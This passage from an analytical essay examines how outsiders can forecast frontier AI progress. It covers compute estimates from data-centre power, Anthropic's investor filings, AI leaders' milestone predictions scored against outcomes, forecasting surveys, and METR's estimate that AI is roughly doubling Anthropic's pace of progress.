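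A change between two versions of the same filing is better evidence. American courts have ruled that it can be misleading to warn that something might happen when it already has, so a company that learns something important has a reason to rewrite the relevant paragraph. Anthropic added the passage on AI-driven acceleration in the week after 26 October. New results may have prompted the addition, but so could comments from regulators or lawyers. Still, assessors using investor filings would benefit from comparing each amendment line by line with the previous version.

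The SEC does not check whether such forecasts are sound. The cover of the S-1 carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the accuracy of the prospectus.

### From a gigawatt to a training run

Suppose that an assessor has learned from permits and images that a developer will have a site with one gigawatt of power. The largest run it could train there depends on the number of chips (*N*), the peak speed of each (*P*), the fraction of that speed the run really achieves (*u*) and its length in seconds (*T*):

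*C* = *N* × *P* × *u* × *T*

A gigawatt supplies about 700,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. That allows about 1,430 watts for each, roughly twice what the chip itself draws, because servers, networking and cooling also need power. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at the 16-bit precision that is common in training. Large runs typically achieve something like 40% of peak speed, since chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Over 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, the result is:

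*C* = 700,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H100, reach about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the same precision but need more power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2025 that ten gigawatts would supply four to five million of the company's chips. At the midpoint of that range, 450,000 chips per gigawatt, the same calculation gives 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP, about 1.6 times the H100 figure. Training at 8-bit precision could roughly double that. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which differ in speed and power use, so an outsider also has to find out which ones a site contains.

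All of this assumes that the whole site works on one run. If it doesn't, the estimate falls in proportion:

| Share of the site used for the run | H100-class chips | Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 25% | 6.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 100% | 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP |

Not knowing the share makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of 1.6 for getting the chip wrong. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a factor of ten is 17 months of growth. An assessor who guesses a share of 32%, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, will be wrong by at most a factor of 3.2 in either direction, or between eight and nine months of growth. The true range may be wider, because a developer can spread a run over several sites or continue it beyond 100 days.

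### How developers divide their computing power

Spending data can narrow the range of plausible training run sizes. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. Most of the research money went to experiments and other work, not to the final training runs of released models. The largest of those final runs, for GPT-4.5, cost perhaps $400 million, though that estimate has a wide margin of error.

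That is less than 6% of the year's computing, but a run doesn't last all year. If GPT-4.5 trained for 100 days and OpenAI's capacity stayed constant, the run would have used about 21% of that capacity while it lasted. The same share of a gigawatt of Blackwell chips would give a run of about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. This central guess is better than nothing, but it rests on one company in one year. Developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning and now serve many more users, and either change could have altered the share.

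Anthropic's filing gives a more recent but slightly unclear figure for the first step of the division. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The $9.7 billion may already include the $2.4 billion. Forlini puts all computing expenses for the second quarter at $5.6 billion. If the two amounts were separate, Anthropic would have spent more in the first quarter than in the second, while its revenue was growing fast. Either way, research and development took between 75% and 80% of the spending, slightly more than Epoch estimated for OpenAI in 2024.

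This suggests that a single run is unlikely to use much more than three-quarters of Anthropic's capacity unless the company turns customers away. That lowers the top of the range a little but doesn't change the bottom, which assumes a developer runs many experiments and one fairly modest pretraining run. To settle the low end, outsiders would need to know how Anthropic divides its research computing between experiments, pretraining and reinforcement learning. A developer could publish those three percentages each year without revealing much to competitors.

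### The investor presentation of 2023

Outsiders have twice learned about an Anthropic training run well before the model existed. In April 2023, TechCrunch published details from documents the company had prepared for investors. Anthropic planned to build a model, with the working name "Claude-Next", that would be ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day. Training it would take on the order of 10^25 FLOP and a cluster with tens of thousands of chips, and the company expected to spend a billion dollars over the following 18 months.

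The size and the timing held up well. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, 11 months after the leak, and Epoch AI estimates from indirect evidence that training it took about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Early access to finished test results would have given outsiders a lead of less than 11 months in every case with reasonably firm dates, including GPT-4. Nobody can check the promise of a model ten times as capable, because the reports give no scale for measuring capability.

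The leak also misled readers about how Anthropic's planned run compared with existing models. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch's estimate, but had kept its size secret. TechCrunch described the planned run as several orders of magnitude larger than the biggest existing models, and readers thought Anthropic was planning to pull far ahead when it was planning to catch up. One company's plan is hard to interpret without knowing what the others have already done.

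In the documents, Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. So far this looks wrong, at least among the leaders, whom Amodei now describes as rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic knew what it was going to build and roughly when, but was much less reliable about the consequences.

### The pretraining run that moved to January

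The second case is Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model "from November to January", a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic delayed the run mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and Lotz adds that Amodei was prepared to postpone the run further.

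This is probably the same delay that Anthropic had mentioned to investors five weeks earlier, though nobody has confirmed it. In both cases the company put off pretraining for more than a month and wanted better protection against the theft of model weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the statement to investors appeared again in the prospectus at the time of the listing, and describes only one delay. But Anthropic wrote about the delay in the past tense in October, before the run was due to start, and gave security as the reason without mentioning alignment.

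If they are, a careful reader of the S-1 could have known in October that Anthropic's next big run was late. Few people seem to have drawn that conclusion. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

A 100-day pretraining run that begins in mid-January will end in late April 2027, and post-training and safety tests come after that. The public is therefore unlikely to get a model from this run before the summer, though Anthropic could release stronger models sooner by doing more reinforcement learning on its existing base models. Amodei did not disclose the run's size, whether it would use a new method or what he expected from it. An assessor can use the new date to move Anthropic's next jump back by six weeks, but still has to guess how big it will be.

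## How company leaders' milestones and outsiders' forecasts turned out

Company leaders sometimes predict when AI will reach particular milestones. Comparing their predictions with what happened, and with outsiders' forecasts for the same period, is one way to test whether private knowledge makes people better forecasters. Since late 2024, leaders have mostly predicted faster progress than occurred, while outsiders have mostly predicted slower progress. The leaders have probably been closer, but many of their statements are so vague that different people would score them differently.

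### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He admitted that the company might "totally fail" at this, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The 2028 system would handle entire research projects and not just answer questions, according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025). Redwood Research quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the company "absolutely may be quite wrong" about the dates but was planning its work around them.

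On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached the goal for the intern. It defined the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

Descriptions from six months earlier sound more demanding. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* described a system that would run experiments autonomously, analyse data and make small scientific discoveries. Arnett (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, also called the planned intern "autonomous". These are journalists' words, so they don't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, and an autonomous intern might still get its tasks from a person. But OpenAI's data suggest that the system needs more help than being given tasks.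 Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, which is much shorter than "a few days".

OpenAI probably met the goal as worded in September, but it is doubtful that it met the goal people had in mind in March. Altman had also said the systems would run on hundreds of thousands of chips, but the September announcement doesn't give the number of chips.

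Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment, and that nobody outside the company can check the work. It accepts that the numbers are probably accurate, but most of them measure how much staff use and spend on AI agents, which is weak evidence that the research got better. It proposes checking whether OpenAI starts releasing better models faster than before. That test is sensible but slow, and a company that holds back its best models could fail it even if its research had improved.

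In OpenAI's defence, it published the figure on human help, which weakens its own claim, and wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge the results. But outsiders could have checked whether it met the goal if OpenAI had, in October 2025, published a sample of tasks, the success rate that would count as a pass, and how much help staff could give.

The March 2028 goal has the same problem, and a miss would also be hard to interpret. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki published his own post that September weekend, calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asking for mandatory safety rules. If OpenAI misses the date, a fair grader would need to know whether it predicted wrongly or decided to go slower.

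### Amodei's forecast about code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the world was three to six months from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of the code. He did not say whose code he meant or how to measure AI's share of it.

Much of the coverage made the forecast bolder. Three days later, Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported it as 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption dropped the "may" from the twelve-month part. On that reading the forecast failed badly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* chose a more generous one, in which Amodei was talking only about his own company, and checked it a little over seven months after he spoke. The result still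 depends on what counts as code:

| What to count | AI's share in October 2025, as Redwood Research estimated it |
|---|---|
| Code that Anthropic merged into shared programs | About 50% |
| The same, for the teams that used AI most | About 90%, but only a minority of teams |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that staff run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% |

Redwood Research judged the forecast by merged code, which is what most people mean when they talk about how much code an engineer writes, and concluded that the forecast was wrong. Amodei had said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it works with. When the interviewer asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, he answered "on many teams", though "not uniformly". A month earlier he had put the share at "70, 80, 90%", and only the top of that range matches the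 forecast.

Redwood Research expected AI to be writing 90% of Anthropic's merged code between 9 and 15 months after the forecast. More recent figures suggest it took at most 18 months. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Even if people wrote all of the May changes and the same number in September, AI would have written about 92% of the September total. These figures count changes, not lines of code, and Anthropic may have started splitting its work into smaller changes. Still, on the generous reading, Amodei's forecast almost certainly came true, up to a year after his deadline.

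This is weak evidence that private knowledge improves forecasts. A chief executive should have a large advantage over outsiders when predicting what his own staff will do in the next six months. Redwood Research's writer, who relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, had expected Amodei to be wrong and claimed "a little over 1 bit" of credit. One bit would mean giving what happened twice the probability that Amodei gave it. If Amodei gave a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, he gave 35% to missing it, and the writer would have given slightly more than 70%. The difference is real, but a single result of this size can easily be luck.

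Critics also complain that the deadline keeps moving. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026) lists three occasions, in March 2025, October 2025 and January 2026, when headlines said Amodei had promised that software engineering would be automated within six months. But writing code is only part of software engineering, and Amodei himself said in March 2025 that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it. Redwood Research guessed that AI would make engineers less than twice as productive at a company where it wrote 90% of the code.

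### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's most important forecast is about what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can finish tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. A company could run millions of copies of it. Amodei repeated this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, but he and Anthropic have not always given the same date for when powerful AI will arrive or sounded equally sure of it.

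Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take "much longer", as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* reported at the time. In March 2025 an Anthropic web page made a much firmer statement and cited the essay for it. The page summarised Anthropic's advice to the US government, which was itself less firm than the page (Anthropic, 2025). skybrian (2026) quotes the passage of the January 2026 essay that gives the date.

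| When | Where | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei's essay | "as early as 2026", with a warning that it could take much longer |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's web page | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's formal advice | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| January 2026 | Amodei's essay, as skybrian quotes it | "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further out |

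Only the web page makes a claim that events could clearly contradict. A claim that something "could" happen by 2027 isn't proved wrong if it doesn't happen. Journalists tend to drop the hedge here too. Fortune (2026), for example, reported the January essay as saying that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years".

Redwood Research read the web page as giving the forecast about a 50% chance of coming true, and in autumn 2025 put its own estimate at 6%. The forecast is still unresolved in December 2026. AI has proved unsolved theorems, which is one of the abilities Amodei listed. But powerful AI should also be able to do all or nearly all of the work of AI research, and in September people at OpenAI were still choosing the research directions and often helping with tasks of a few hours.

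Anthropic published no intermediate predictions, so Redwood Research worked out what would have to happen in 2026 for the company to be right. By September, AI would have to usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a person many months, and by December it would have to do all research engineering. Redwood Research itself expected much less. It predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would usually succeed at tasks that take a person nearly a day. OpenAI's claim about tasks of "a few days" falls between these two predictions, closer to Redwood's. However, OpenAI is a different company, and it graded itself and allowed for human help.

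Redwood Research, an outsider, clearly underestimated AI companies' revenue. It expected their annualised revenue (the current rate of income scaled up to a full year) to be around $100 billion at the start of May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached that by July 2026, at least nine months sooner.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has been more cautious than Amodei. Lockwood, who has collected leaders' predictions, records him as saying that AGI would "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035. In October 2026 Hassabis said it was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger, which treats this as the near end of his earlier range of five to ten years. It is slightly earlier than that, since three years from October 2026 is October 2029 and the period in Lockwood's list begins in 2030.

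Hassabis and Amodei both see unreleased models and know their companies' plans, yet their forecasts were at least three years apart. Some of the gap may come from definitions, because "AGI" and "powerful AI" may differ in meaning. But if private knowledge largely determined leaders' forecasts, two leaders with similar knowledge should not have disagreed so much. Lockwood also lists the chief executive of the Chinese company Baidu, who expected AGI to take more than ten years.

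Company leaders did poorly on a stricter scorecard. By early September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the eleven predictions it tracks. One came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures include Amodei's prediction on code, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be the boldest, and gives no credit for predictions that are off by a few months.

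### What outsiders expected of 2025

Outsiders' forecasts are easier to grade because forecasting surveys collect numerical predictions. Epoch AI reviewed one such survey with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, the newsletter that ran it. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. They could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

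| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems, where a human expert scores 1 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
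| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasters were nearly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath and too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue. Even though progress was fast that year, their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. Some had reasoned that companies train their models specifically to do well on this test, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and isn't sure why scores didn't get closer to 90%.

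Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels in its safety framework. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

Some of these forecasters predicted low scores on Cybench because they wrongly expected developers to avoid reporting high ones, which might bring more scrutiny. The same reasoning may have contributed a little to the low forecast for weapons risks.

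Two mistakes contributed about equally to making the revenue forecasts too low. The survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for December was about $6.4 billion, 1.36 times as much. Forecasters then expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, whereas it grew about 4.8-fold, 1.4 times as much. Company staff with access to the accounts could have avoided the first mistake, but they would have avoided the second only if they had also foreseen the growth.

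The FrontierMath forecasts serve roughly as an experiment on how much a company's internal results help outsiders predict progress. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% in the company's own tests, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. OpenAI's figure therefore made outsiders more accurate but slightly too optimistic, perhaps because Epoch AI's own test of o3 gave only about 19%. The median for the whole group was very accurate partly because the two groups' errors offset each other.

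These forecasters were unusual for outsiders, since nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. In 2025, people with such early dates predicted higher benchmark scores for the next twelve months than the rest did. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be chance.

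General forecasters did much worse. You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent* describes an earlier tournament in which participants forecast progress on four AI benchmarks. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the levels that models reached in 2025, and AI experts gave 24.6%.

### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored the previous 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months.

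Todd belongs to LEAP, a panel that regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. After joining in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most of the panel expected. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

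| Measure | Forecast | What happened | How late the forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 | At least 12 months |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 | At least 12 months |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 | 8 months |
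| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | At least 5 months |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 | About 28 years |

These forecasts lagged behind actual progress, and the gaps were large for such short-term forecasts. Todd thought a score of 32% on FrontierMath was up to 16 months away, but it came within four.

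But secrecy can't explain all of this. The people who answered AI Digest's survey around the end of 2024 expected a score of 40% on the same benchmark by the end of 2025. Todd had at least seven more months of public results, but he expected a score below 40% even by the end of 2026, and his forecast was much worse than theirs.

He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. He writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

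An AI company could have helped prevent the first mistake by disclosing why progress had sped up and whether it expected the faster pace to continue. Todd could have avoided the second, which was a mistake of method, by drawing the graph differently.

Few people inside or outside the companies foresaw the results in mathematics. The researchers who gave the date of 2054 had published at leading AI conferences. Todd put the chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027 at only 7%. He had assumed that solving hard problems with known answers was a long way from producing new ideas. He credits Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, with predicting such a result in July 2025, when the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

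Outsiders did well where change was slow. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Among the bolder outsiders, Todd expected leading AI companies to have revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. He counts *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

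### Why leaders may have come closer

Leaders may have done better than most outsiders because they knew more. They may instead be optimists who happened to speak during a period of rapid progress, or they may have had the power to make their own predictions come true. We can't tell from Todd's scoring which explanation is right, partly because the leaders and the panels predicted different things. For example, no leader quoted here gave a number for FrontierMath, and no panel predicted how much of Anthropic's code AI would write.

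The evidence that private knowledge improves forecasts is weaker than it looks. Amodei's forecast about code was too early even for his own company, and Hassabis, with similar access, expected AGI years later than Amodei expected powerful AI. The best evidence that internal information helps comes from the o3 case, in which one early result from OpenAI removed most of the error in outsiders' forecasts.

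Optimism explains the overall pattern better than private knowledge does. Leaders' forecasts did badly in late 2024, when the largest training runs seemed to disappoint, and looked good once progress sped up. Their worst misses, such as Altman's on AI agents in the workforce, were about how quickly people and businesses would adopt AI, where change has been slower. Someone who always predicts fast progress would get similar results without any private knowledge. But the bolder forecasters in AI Digest's survey had no advantage in 2025, so optimism alone may not explain the pattern.

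OpenAI's research intern is the clearest example of a company influencing the outcome its leader predicted. According to AI Productivity's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, OpenAI redirected its entire research operation towards this goal. OpenAI also decided what counted as reaching it. Altman's success therefore shows that OpenAI can carry out a plan, which helps in judging the March 2028 date, but it doesn't show that he can predict AI progress in general.

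To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to put the same dated questions to several groups of people. They should include company staff who have seen unreleased results, colleagues at the same company who haven't, and outsiders who expect equally fast progress. Some questions should concern the company's own next model, some a rival's, and some a result that the company isn't aiming for. Each explanation would produce a different pattern:

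| Comparison | Private knowledge | General optimism | Power over the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who have seen unreleased results against colleagues who haven't | Those with access do better | No difference | No difference |
| Questions about their own company against questions about rivals | Better on their own company | No difference | Better on their own company |
| The company's announced goals against results it isn't aiming for | No difference | No difference | Better on the goals |
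| Periods of fast progress against periods of slow progress | Good in both | Good only when progress is fast | Good in both, but only on the goals |

LEAP already asks industry leaders and superforecasters the same questions, so it could run much of this test if it also recorded who had seen unreleased results. Companies would have to let staff take part, and would probably agree only if the answers stayed sealed until the models were public, because an employee's forecast can reveal confidential information. The test would also take several years, because scores on nearly every benchmark exceed expectations in a year of fast progress, and even fifty questions from that year would mostly measure the same thing.

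A quicker method is to ask well-informed outsiders for a forecast before and after showing them a company's private evidence. Their temperament stays the same and they have no power over the result, so if little else happens between the two forecasts, any change must come from the evidence.

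## What forecasters changed when private evidence was disclosed in autumn 2026

Something close to this before-and-after test took place between August and November 2026. In August the AI Futures Project published a forecast based on what outsiders could know. On 5 November METR published its conclusions about the pace of progress at Anthropic, using the company's internal data. Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecast forward by at least a year. The test was imperfect, because the forecasters saw METR's conclusions but little of the evidence behind them, and they learned other things in those three months. But most of the steps have dates, so the lag can be measured.

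### Signs of a faster pace before September

By spring 2026, public data already pointed to faster progress. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed the acceleration to models trained to reason step by step. That explanation gave forecasters no particular reason to expect the pace to keep rising, as it might if AI were speeding up AI research.

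Benjamin Todd weighed the same question after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, was slightly above METR's trend line for task length at 50% success, though well within the margin of error, and on the line or a little below it at 80%. Based on Mythos's score on Anthropic's capability index, Todd expected it to complete tasks of about six hours with 80% success, which would be six months of progress in two months. One model that far above the line could mean a faster trend or just a big jump.

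Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it wrote that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the figure would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Under that assumption, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output in every economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

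Other outsiders didn't believe Anthropic's numbers. When Anthropic reported a survey in which staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos, Redwood Research replied with a post titled *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. Redwood asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent answering it, and suggested that Anthropic leave such surveys out if it didn't think they meant much.

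By August, outsiders knew that models were improving faster and that AI was helping Anthropic's staff, but not how much of the faster improvement was due to that help. The AI Futures Project wrote in its August update that its forecasts had become slightly earlier, and that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident in them. Its original model had relied on METR's time horizons, which cover only public models, to predict when AI would be able to take over coding.

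### What OpenAI and Amodei disclosed in September

On 6 September OpenAI published its figures on agent use. The ratio of agent workdays to human ones had more than tripled in about two and a half months, to 3.1 by mid-August. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the figure measures only how long agents run, converted into eight-hour days, and not how fast research is going. If a researcher leaves three agents working all day on ideas that turn out to be useless, OpenAI counts three agent workdays.

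OpenAI also reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. It said the findings fitted many employees' impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it did not quantify the acceleration.

Six days later, Dario Amodei made a stronger statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that "since roughly this summer, AI has been advancing drastically faster", mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors, and gave this as one of his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. He didn't say how much faster AI was advancing. In the same essay, he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

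Neither disclosure seems to have changed Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast much. In August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. In late September, after three weeks of public statements from the companies, he testified to the Senate that there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. The two milestones aren't identical, but they are close enough to compare.

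### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. Brinsa reports that the team neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so its findings rest on company records and interviews with staff.

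Those records covered more than benchmark scores. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measures from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, and "forecasts of a future model's metrics". So METR saw at least some of what a developer expects from a model that outsiders know nothing about.

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR compared how fast scores on it, including those of unreleased models, had risen before and after October 2025. The answer depended a good deal on how it did the comparison:

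| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Brinsa adds that most of the alternative methods fit the data about as well as the main one. Not everyone on the team agreed with METR's overall judgement, which also drew on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, which have checkable results. Improvement on open-ended work may be slower.

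Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump, with the same pace of progress before and after it. That argument fails once the later unreleased models are included, because they continue the steeper line. The distinction matters because only a faster pace makes long-range forecasts wrong by more than short-range ones.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 METR guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps" 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

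The 80% is the weakest part of the estimate for an outside reader, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Cotra (2026) makes this point herself in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

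### From twice as fast to a factor of 1.7

The AI Futures Project was interested mainly in the part of the acceleration that AI had caused, because only that part should grow as AI improves. Lifland and colleagues took METR's two figures, a doubled pace and an 80% share, and concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result. If the various causes multiply each other, AI's factor is

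2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

and if they add up, it is 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8. Starting from the index estimate of 1.9 instead of the rounded 2 gives 1.67 or 1.72.

The number is uncertain because it depends on which of METR's figures goes into the calculation. The low figure of 1.3 gives an AI factor of 1.2, the high figure of 3 gives 2.4, and the 1.4 that METR found when it included all developers' models gives 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. That forecast by a well-informed outsider was either nearly right or badly wrong, depending on which of METR's figures is closest to the truth.

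A factor of 1.7 for overall progress implies that AI helps individual researchers by much more than that. Cotra explains why, starting from a doubling of overall progress:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra speed, so they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. (That would be right if methods had supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier progress.)
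2. To find better methods, researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, their speed-up has to be the square of the improvement in methods. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 in the first step, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the necessary speed-up is higher still, maybe 10 times.

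Staff who voted with emoji in polls on Anthropic's internal chat said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra thinks this fits surprisingly well with a figure of 10. The agreement is weak support for either number, because METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

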